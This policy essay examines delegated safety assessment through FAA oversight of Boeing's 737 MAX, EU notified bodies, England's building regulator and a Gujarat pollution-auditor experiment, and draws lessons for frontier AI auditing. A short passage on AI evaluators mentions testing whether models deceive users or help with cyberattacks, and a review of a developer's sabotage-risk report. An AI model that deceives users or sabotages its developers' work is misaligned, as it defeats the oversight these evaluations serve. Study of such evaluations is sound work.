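# Safeguards that make delegated safety assessment trustworthy

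## How safety assessment is delegated and how it fails

In delegated safety assessment, a regulator relies on a safety judgement made by someone outside the regulator. Governments use it widely. In the United States, private laboratories and inspectors check imported food, children's products and medical devices against federal rules, and engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers decide whether parts of a new design meet airworthiness standards. In the European Union, private firms certify the riskier kinds of product before they go on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and that governments supervise the auditors.

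Wherever safety assessment is delegated, an assessor employed or hired by the company has reasons to be lenient, and a regulator that has handed over the work may not notice the leniency.

### Why regulators delegate

The most obvious reason for delegating safety assessment is a shortage of staff. Hampton (2015), in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, reviewed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The civil aviation industry then comprised more than 200,000 aircraft, 1,600 approved manufacturers and 5,400 aircraft operators, and Hampton accepted that government employees could not oversee every part of it. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2004) that about 13,600 designees, the private people and organisations to whom the FAA delegates certification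 work, carried out 90 percent of certification activities. The FAA says it leaves routine certification to designees so that its staff can concentrate on safety-critical questions and new technology.

More staff would not solve the problem, because much of the knowledge is in industry. The engineers who designed a new flight-control system usually understand it best. The gap between industry and government may be even wider in AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to keep up with the technology.

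Companies want quick approval. ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, lists faster access to the market among the benefits of private assessment, as well as the chance to satisfy several countries' regulators at once. Private assessors may also inspect more often than an agency could, which can be a real gain where government inspections would be rare. But delegation saves agencies less than it seems to, because they must still oversee the assessors, and ACUS tells them to weigh that cost before they choose.

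### Three arrangements

An in-house designee is an employee of the assessed company whom the regulator has authorised to make findings on its behalf. The FAA does this on a large scale through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates certification work to a unit inside a company. Boeing's unit had over 1,000 members when a panel ordered by Congress examined it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Unit members inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. Boeing pays them, but when they perform a delegated function they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

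Adams and Reese, a law firm that advises aviation companies, describes how the unit works. The FAA screens and approves each member, who may split the week between ordinary company work and FAA work. The unit can find that a new design complies with the rules and assemble the case for it, but only the FAA can issue the type certificate, which approves the design. The type certificate is therefore a retained item, meaning an approval that the regulator does not delegate. A unit with the right authority can issue the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the unit.

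An outside assessor is a separate organisation that examines a company's product or practices and reports on them. In the EU, notified bodies do this job. They are organisations that member states designate to check products against EU law. Compliance Gate's *Notified Bodies in the European Union*, a commercial guide for manufacturers and importers, gives Intertek and TÜV Rheinland as examples. The manufacturer hires and pays the notified body. The European Commission calls this work a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest, but a service business wants to please its customers even when the public interest requires it to refuse them, as it sometimes does.

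American programmes work similarly. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, found eight of them at six federal agencies. In six of the eight, companies could show compliance only by hiring a private assessor. US agencies generally keep their legal authority in these programmes, as ACUS points out, and use the assessor's results in their own enforcement. The outside assessor therefore supplies evidence, whereas an ODA unit member makes a finding on the FAA's behalf.

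With self-declaration, the company assesses its own product and states that it complies. EU law allows this for many lower-risk goods; Compliance Gate describes notified bodies as gatekeepers for the higher-risk products that a manufacturer may not assess alone. ACUS accepts that self-assessment can be adequate for some regulatory purposes. Self-assessment is cheap and fast, but the regulator has only the company's word that the product complies until it checks for itself.

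### Four ways delegation fails

Management can pressure the assessor. US law defines interference with a unit member broadly enough to cover harassment, threats and other duties that conflict with the delegated work. The FAA's expert panel also found subtler ways to apply pressure. Boeing had moved the management of its ODA unit away from the design engineers and business units, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but it was still possible through salary decisions and furlough rankings. Some unit members told the panel that their leaders had begun to treat them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked. Pressure can arise without bad intent, because an assessor's career depends on people whose schedule an adverse finding would delay. The panel drew on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, which are good evidence that employees perceive pressure but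 much weaker evidence of how often it changes a finding.

Outside assessors depend on the companies they assess for business. A company that can choose among several assessors can switch to the least demanding one. An assessor who foresees this has reason to soften a report before anyone complains, so the company can get a favourable report without asking for it. The incentive is stronger when a few large clients supply most of an assessor's income. Brundage and colleagues cite the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples, and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effects of changing the payment rules.

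Honest assessors also make mistakes because they lack skill or information. At Boeing, experienced engineers left or retired during the pandemic, and the FAA's expert panel worried that those who stayed had less time to train newcomers because they were doing more of the delegated work. Missing information is harder to detect. An assessor who sees only what the company chooses to show can follow every procedure and still certify a dangerous product, as happened when a notified body certified French breast implants containing unapproved industrial silicone.

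A regulator that delegates safety assessments can lose the ability to notice errors. Its staff fall out of practice, and it ends up checking that a file is complete without being able to tell whether it is right. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), which followed the two 737 MAX crashes, compared the FAA with its European counterpart, EASA. Before approving a design, the FAA checks that the manufacturer's file is complete and reviews compliance decisions in high-risk areas, but it does not customarily re-examine the technical basis for those decisions. EASA's engineers do examine the technical basis, choosing what to look at according to risk. GAO could not say whether either method produces safer aircraft.

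Thin staffing makes this worse. The DOT Office of Inspector General, summarising Hampton's audit, reported that the FAA had no comprehensive process for determining how many people it needed to oversee ODA units. In 2024 the FAA's expert panel heard that experienced people were leaving both the FAA and Boeing. It also heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

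Sources differ on whether these failures discredit delegation itself. Adams and Reese say that no evidence shows the ODA concept is inherently flawed, and that results depend on the people and procedures involved. Brundage and colleagues are more critical, concluding from the 737 MAX that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest. But EASA also relies on manufacturers' employees, and no large regulator seems likely to stop doing so, so the practical dispute is over the safeguards.

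| Failure | Safeguards that answer it |
|---|---|
| Management presses the assessor | Separate supervisors who decide the assessor's pay and career; legal protection for those who report problems; a direct channel to the regulator |
| The company buys a favourable opinion | Someone other than the company chooses or pays the assessor; rotation (a required change of assessor after a fixed period); a cooling-off period before anyone moves between assessor and company |
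| The assessor lacks skill or information | Accreditation (an authority's formal recognition, which it can withdraw, that an assessor is competent and impartial); a right of access to records, products and staff |
| The regulator stops noticing errors | Retained items; backchecks (independent repeats of an assessor's test or measurement); enough expert staff to do both |

ACUS advises agencies to match the strictness of such rules to the harm that a violation could do. A safeguard against one failure can worsen another. At Boeing, some employees told the FAA's expert panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members, and others said that a heated technical argument could look like interference. The rule against pressuring assessors had begun to reduce the information they received. Rotation carries a similar risk, since a new assessor knows the product less well than the old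 one.

### Evaluators and safety staff in AI

An AI evaluator is an outside assessor that tests AI models or examines their developers' safety practices. Much of the work involves giving a model tasks to see, for example, whether it can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users. Some evaluators attack the model's safeguards to see which attacks succeed. A few review the developer's reasoning, as the research organisation METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

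The evaluator most resembles a notified body, since it is a separate organisation and sometimes takes the developer's money. But its position is weaker, because a state designates notified bodies and EU law obliges makers of certain products to use one. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in outside assessment voluntarily and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that used confidential information. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Because evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access, a developer could obtain a favourable opinion by rationing that access, even without paying a fee. The British and American government institutes that test models before release are an exception, because the state does the assessment itself.

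Safety staff are an AI developer's employees who test its models, assess their risks or check that the company follows its safety rules. Like a unit member at Boeing, they judge the product of an employer that pays their salary and sets the launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

The main difference is that safety staff usually have no authority from a regulator. If a unit member declines to find that a part complies, the company lacks a finding it needs from the FAA, whereas the company's own rules determine what effect a safety researcher's objection to a release has. When the developer then publishes its account of the model's safety, the arrangement is closest to self-declaration, however independent-minded its staff are. The ODA protections against interference depend on the unit member's role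 as the FAA's representative, so AI companies cannot copy them unless a law or a contract first gives safety staff a comparable role.

### How to judge a safeguard

A written procedure is weak evidence that a safeguard works. When the FAA's expert panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its ODA reforms were working, Boeing supplied none. For any safeguard, it makes sense to ask which failure it should stop, what evidence shows that it does, and what it needs to work.

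The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks, which made it possible to see whether Boeing's unit was passing aircraft that government inspectors would have held back. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types. Few safeguards have evidence this direct, because few regulators compare their own work with the delegate's. However, Boeing knew about the arrangement while it ran, and the result concerns finished aircraft at the end of a production line. It is weak evidence about approving a new design, where a mistake can stay hidden for years. The comparison also required inspectors who could still do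 the job themselves, and a regulator can lose that ability by delegating.

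## Deciding which assessments the regulator keeps

A regulator that cannot examine everything has to choose what to examine itself. It chooses early, before the design is final, and largely from documents the company has written. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software on the 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes. The FAA had at first kept the review of MCAS's safety documents, but later delegated that review to Boeing's ODA unit.

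### Sorting the items

The FAA first considers the company applying for an ODA. Adams and Reese explain that the company needs enough staff, facilities and experience of the FAA's procedures, and that the FAA needs its own staff to manage the arrangement. The team that oversees the ODA unit can limit the unit's authority to suit its staffing and experience. For example, the team might let the unit assess cabin fittings but leave software assessments to the FAA.

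The manufacturer next submits certification plans, which set out the rules that each part of the aircraft must meet and how the manufacturer intends to show compliance. For each finding, the FAA then decides whether its own engineers or the unit will make it. That decision should depend on how bad a failure could be, how new the design is, how far the safety case relies on untested assumptions, and how well the unit has done similar work before.

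Aviation engineers grade failures by their consequences. A catastrophic failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard, while a hazardous one would badly reduce the safety margin and might kill a few. A mistake in assessing a reading light matters much less than a mistake in assessing the flight controls, so the FAA can let even a mediocre unit assess the light.

Assessing a new design is harder to delegate because the written rules may not cover the ways it can fail. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) describes MCAS as such a design. The report is by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that examined the MAX's certification after the crashes. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot. Aircraft normally use the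 stabilizer for trim, which holds the nose steady without constant effort from the pilot, and the people who wrote the regulations had never considered using it to change the feel of the column. An assessor could have checked the design against every existing rule without noticing the danger.

Boeing's case for MCAS also relied on the assumption that a pilot would notice a malfunction in one second and react in three more. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The arithmetic is right, but the review team found no study that supported the four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events that the pilots expected. The regulator has good reason to check an assumption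 like this itself, since any error in it will affect every calculation that uses it.

The unit's record is the easiest of these considerations to document. By 2019 the FAA had records of ten years of corrective actions at Boeing's unit, and the review team urged it to search them for recurring problems. The team also recommended that the FAA write objective criteria for its involvement and apply them throughout a project, because an item that looked routine in the first year may no longer be routine by the fourth.

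### The 2020 limit on delegation

Before 2020, the U.S. Code required the FAA to "delegate fully" each function in a company's approved procedures manual. The FAA could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety required the limit, and the agency then had to help the company return to full authority. In *Opening Statement*, testimony to a Senate committee, de Luis (2024) said that every FAA authorization act for 20 years had pushed more responsibility towards manufacturers. De Luis, an aerospace engineer, sat on the FAA's expert panel and lost a sister in the second MAX crash.

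In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress removed the "delegate fully" wording and added a limit to the main statute on delegation, now in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*. The limit applies to any "critical system design feature" of a transport-category airplane, the class that includes airliners. The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance on such a feature, or the review of its safety assessment, "until the Administrator has reviewed and validated any underlying assumptions related to human factors". A feature is critical if its failure, alone or together with other failures, could be catastrophic or hazardous. The definition expressly covers novel and unusual features. The limit does not apply if the FAA decides the matter is a routine task.

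This limit is narrow. Congress lets the FAA delegate the finding, however new the feature is, once the agency has validated the assumptions about how crews will behave. The limit does not apply to features that are new but not dangerous, or to assumptions on other subjects, such as how often a sensor fails. It would still have covered MCAS, because Boeing's own assessment treated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, and the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds concerns human factors.

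### How MCAS escaped review

Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the MAX as a version of the existing 737, and the FAA approved the first model in March 2017. The rule for changed products required a new assessment only of the parts that had changed and the parts they affected. Boeing first designed MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling in tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall. The review team's chair said this turned a "relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive" one.

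According to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS acted on readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. A faulty sensor set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

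At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as work went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not find this to be common practice at the FAA. Accepting a plan means agreeing to how the company will prove compliance, so the FAA had delegated some of the planning as well as the findings. The FAA at first retained the system safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too.

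The FAA might have reconsidered if the documents had shown how MCAS's role had expanded. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed role. Many of the project's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary.

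The Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard of the changes but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. The FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand MCAS because its description had been removed from the draft crew manual. No group had complete information, and FAA engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash.

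The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. With two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, the office had to make the retained findings and also audit the unit. Such a shortage gives an office a reason, unrelated to safety, to delegate an item. The review team recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers so that it would never have to choose which items to keep based on a lack of staff.

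A closer look at the safety assessment might have revealed a questionable calculation. The probability of a hazardous failure had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The system's chance of failing then only had to be one in ten thousand or less, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The review team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, and said using it this way was not standard in the industry.

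The official investigations differ over where the blame lies. The House committee's Democratic staff cited faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. That finding is more worrying for anyone designing such a system, because better compliance with the process would not have helped.

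The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It expected that a formal paper on the new use of the stabilizer would have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team wrote this with hindsight, after about four months' work. But its argument is more persuasive than a general call for more oversight because the team identified a specific step that the FAA would have taken and what the step would have uncovered.

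The FAA has since kept much more of this work. When it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday, a security news site. For the smaller MAX-7, which it approved in August 2026 after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other novel or safety-critical areas. Redesigning the engine anti-ice system and other equipment took up some of that decade, so it is a poor measure of how much time approval takes when the FAA keeps more of the work.

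### Withdrawing and returning Boeing's certificates

The FAA can also take back a function it has delegated, and it can do so selectively. The statute lets it rescind a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. When the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and later the 787, it left the rest of Boeing's ODA in place, and in 2025 it renewed the ODA for another three years.

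The U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations* sets out how a company regains authority that the FAA has limited. The FAA's ODA Office can require a corrective action plan, and the company reports when it has carried out the plan. The office then reassesses the company's performance and must lift the limitation immediately if the performance "meets objectives". The statute does not define the objectives, so whether a company regains its authority depends heavily on the test the FAA chooses.

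The FAA tested Boeing through the trial in alternate weeks, which it announced as a limited delegation covering only some aircraft (FAA, 2025). Based on the results, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority to certify 737 MAX and 787 planes in July 2026. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told Shepardson (2026) that the aim had been to make decisions more collaboratively without softening the requirements.

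It is less clear what the FAA gained by holding the certificates for so long. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air, and investigators found that bolts were missing. The FAA had given that aircraft its final approval itself, because Boeing had no authority to issue MAX certificates at the time. An inspector who sees a finished aircraft has little chance of noticing a missing bolt behind a panel. The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in 2025. Now that Boeing is issuing certificates again, the FAA has moved inspectors to the critical stages of assembly, where they can see more.

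### Medical implants and tall buildings

Europe's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 reserves an expert review for a public panel but leaves the decision with the notified body. The review covers implants in the highest risk class and certain devices that deliver or remove medicines. The notified body first assesses the manufacturer's clinical evidence, then sends its report to the panel of independent experts, which the European Commission appoints. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion, based on whether the device is new and could have a major effect on health, and whether similar devices have begun to cause more harm. If it decides to give one, it must do so within 60 days of receiving the file.

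The notified body may depart from the opinion but must justify doing so. This makes the review fairly cheap and quick, and it means that people the manufacturer does not pay judge whether a device is novel. The exemptions are more troubling, because a manufacturer that modifies its own device for the same purpose can avoid the panel if it satisfies the notified body that the changes do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Boeing also presented the MAX as a modification of an existing product, and the important change was part of that modification.

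In England, whether the regulator keeps the assessment of a building depends mostly on the building's height. Developers could once choose a private inspector to check that a residential tower met the building regulations. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Parliament ended that choice for higher-risk buildings, broadly those with at least two homes that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Since October 2023, a public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has had to approve the design of these buildings before construction starts, at a stage called Gateway Two.

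Height is easy to measure, so a developer cannot argue that a 20-storey tower is familiar and needs no government review. But height is a crude guide to danger. A badly designed six-storey block can fall below the height threshold, while fairly simple work in a tall building has to wait for government review.

The regulations allow 12 weeks for a decision on a new building and eight for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. By 2025 the queue had become very long, and decisions were taking far longer than those limits. That June, the government announced new leadership, a fast-track process and more than 100 extra staff, and in January 2026 it moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a body of its own. By June 2026 the regulator was approving new homes faster than applications arrived, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the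 tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026), and in the latest 12 weeks it had decided on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes.

Approvals can still take a long time even when the queue is shrinking. Loc (2026) reports in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* that an approval took 33 weeks in October, and that the number of residential buildings waiting for cladding repairs had risen by 12 percent since January. Delay in these cases prolongs the risk to residents, who live behind unsafe cladding while the regulator considers how to replace it. Simmons (2026) points out in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* that uncertainty over approvals also prolongs rebuilding after a fire or flood, which increases the bills for temporary accommodation and lost rent.

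### An illustration of the hours

In an invented example, a project has 500 items and the regulator has 6,000 staff hours for it. A full review of one item takes 80 hours, so reviewing everything would take 40,000 hours, nearly seven times what the regulator has. If the regulator tried to review them all with the same staff, it would build up a queue like the one in England.

Suppose instead that an engineer spends four hours screening each item to see whether it needs a full review. The screening takes 500 × 4 = 2,000 hours. The remaining 4,000 hours are enough for 4,000 ÷ 80 = 50 full reviews, a tenth of the items.

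| Approach | Hours spent screening | Full reviews possible |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 75 |
| Four hours on each item | 2,000 | 50 |
| Four hours on each item, and again on 100 items that change | 2,400 | 45 |
| Eight hours on each item | 4,000 | 25 |

Screening takes up the capacity for 25 full reviews, leaving the regulator with 50 instead of 75. Suppose that 20 of the 500 items hide a serious problem. If the regulator reviewed 75 items at random, it would reach about three of them, so the 50 reviews do better if the screeners pick out at least four. Screening again after design changes takes the capacity for five more reviews, and it might have caught MCAS.

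The regulator could save time by asking the company which items are new or dangerous. If the company flagged only 15 of the 20 such items, the regulator could review all 15 in 1,200 hours, and the system would seem excellent. But the regulator wouldn't review the five missed items, and would learn about them only through accidents.

### Who decides that an item is new

On the 737 MAX, Boeing largely decided which assessments the FAA kept. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports the inspector general's findings that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not name MCAS among them. The FAA said in its defence that its process "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers" (Insurance Journal, 2020). That reliance is the weakness, because a regulator that needs the company's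 candour to find the dangerous items has no protection when the company is mistaken or has something to hide.

A company has commercial reasons to call a new design familiar, since a new feature brings more questions and may delay the launch. It can also honestly mistake a new design for a familiar one. Boeing had already installed a system called MCAS on a military tanker based on the 767, so its engineers may have considered the MAX version familiar. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the two versions differed enough in function and design that Boeing should have presented the second as new. An AI developer that chooses which new capabilities to show a government tester would have the same incentives and could make the same honest mistake.

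Congress has only partly dealt with this. The 2020 limit applies when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The FAA defines those terms, but the manufacturer is the first to classify each failure. If the manufacturer classifies a dangerous failure as minor, the FAA may never learn that the limit should have applied.

The review team's most useful proposal here was that manufacturers describe every change of function to the FAA as early as possible, whatever hazard grade they have provisionally given it. The company would then report the facts, and the regulator would judge their importance. The FAA would receive many trivial reports, each of which would take some of the screening time in the illustration. As the team recommended, it would also have to refuse descriptions scattered across several documents, or its engineers would spend the four hours looking for the item. And it would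 have to sample the items that the company had called routine, because nothing else would show whether the company had labeled them honestly.

Since the 2020 reforms, neither the FAA nor the company may prohibit unit members from talking to FAA staff, so an engineer who disagrees with the company's label can tell the regulator. At the time of the MAX, Boeing's procedures required unit members to try to settle such questions inside the unit first, and there were signs of undue pressure on them. The rule for changed products leaves a larger gap. The Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended in 2021 that the FAA update the rule to address new technology in old designs, and still lists that recommendation as open.

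## Choosing, paying and rotating outside assessors

When a regulator delegates safety assessment, much of the work goes to outside assessors, who are usually chosen and paid by the company they assess. A simple calculation shows when such an assessor would profit from being lenient.

### What a false pass is worth

An assessor who shades a report, making a product look safer or cleaner than it is, keeps the client's future business but risks a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of its accreditation. Shading pays on average if

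V > p × F

where V is the value of the business that an honest report would lose, p is the chance that someone detects the false report, and F is the penalty. Suppose the business is worth 100 and the penalty is 1,000. With a 2 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the assessor gains 80 by shading. With a 20 percent chance, the expected penalty is 200 and the assessor loses 100. The break-even point is 10 percent.

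| Change | Business at stake | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Backchecks | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | No |
| Regulator chooses the assessor | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | No |
| Rotation halves the remaining business | 50 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Penalty six times as large | 100 | 2% | 6,000 | 120 | No |

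Backchecks raise the chance of detection. If the regulator chooses the assessor, a lenient report no longer wins the next contract. The assessor may still hope to sell the company other services, so the table leaves 10 at stake. Rotation reduces the business at stake because the assessor will soon lose the client anyway. A cooling-off period reduces the stake further by removing the prospect of a well-paid job with the client.

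A larger penalty seems the cheapest reform because it costs the regulator nothing until it is imposed, but assessors will discount it if they expect the regulator to hesitate. A regulator may be reluctant to ruin a firm over one report, especially if few other firms can do the work.

A fixed penalty also works badly against an assessor with many clients. Suppose an assessor shades reports for 15 clients worth 100 each, and each report has a separate 20 percent chance of detection. The chance that at least one is detected is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 percent. If the assessor pays the 1,000 penalty only once, the expected cost is about 965, against a gain of 1,500. Withdrawing accreditation is a better deterrent because the assessor would lose all 15 clients.

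The formula leaves out the cost of testing, which an assessor saves by inventing a result. If the fee doesn't cover an honest test, only dishonest assessors can make a profit. The formula also leaves out character. Some assessors would not lie for any amount of money, so the formula describes the pressure on assessors better than it predicts what any one of them will do.

### The Gujarat experiment

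Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested several of these reforms together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a system the state's High Court set up in 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water. The auditor reported to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

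The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report and close a factory that filed none. But an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Factories under the ordinary rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factories both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

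The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were chosen at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, which had to accept the choice. The auditor's fee for each plant was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. It came from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.

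Engineering colleges then backchecked 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on these backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor could therefore lose 17,500 rupees per audit through inaccuracy without the board having to strike anyone off.

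Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning of this, so their reports show what auditors did when they expected nobody to check.

The auditors had been making up results. They reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the colleges' backchecks found that 59 percent did. The auditors put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because making up a compliant reading was cheaper than taking a real one. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

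The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. But auditors of plants under the new rules still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at treated plants than at plants that had hired them directly. This is the most informative result for anyone designing such a system, because it rules out the explanation that the new rules attracted more honest firms. Most of the bias in Gujarat went away when the incentives changed, which also bears on the argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

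### Effects on pollution

Treated plants also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the other group. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary, and these varied widely. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, while the legal limit was 30.

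Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimated reduction for air was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the result sound more uniform than it was. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

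The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened it with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, even if its audit was honest. More honest assessors will not make a product safer if the regulator ignores what they report.

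The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The benefit figure depends mostly on assumptions about how much harm pollution does, and the researchers called the figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment cannot show

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and backchecks together because there were too few plants to test them separately, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. They added the bonus a year later, and at that point the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations after a year of decline. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise backcheck, which is some evidence that the checks mattered too.

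Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor who wanted more work would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some risk of a backcheck. Random assignment alone would not help an auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements. The argument is plausible, and it is a reason to be wary of any regulator that adopts only the cheapest part and cites the whole experiment as evidence.

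The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges doing the backchecks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Roughly 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, and there are signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were the most likely to avoid audits. Changing how companies get an assessor does not stop them from avoiding assessment altogether.

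The most serious limit on applying this scheme to safety assessment is that it relies on pollution being measurable. If the auditor reports 140 and the college measures 400 a few days later, one of them is probably wrong, and a formula can turn the difference into a bonus. A second reading can't check a judgement that pilots will react to a malfunction in four seconds. Two honest experts may disagree about it, and the event that would settle the question may never happen, or may happen only in a crash. For tests that can be repeated, a regulator could still base assessors' pay on how closely the results match. Paying them to agree with a second expert's judgement would encourage them to guess what that expert will say.

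### What Gujarat and India did next

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. In January 2015 the board issued a new audit scheme that cited the experiment. According to 3ie, which funded the research, the scheme included random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors automatically, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the match. Each factory pays a fixed fee for its audit, whereas factories in the trial paid nothing into the pool. Factories still have little leverage over their auditors, because they cannot choose them or negotiate the price.

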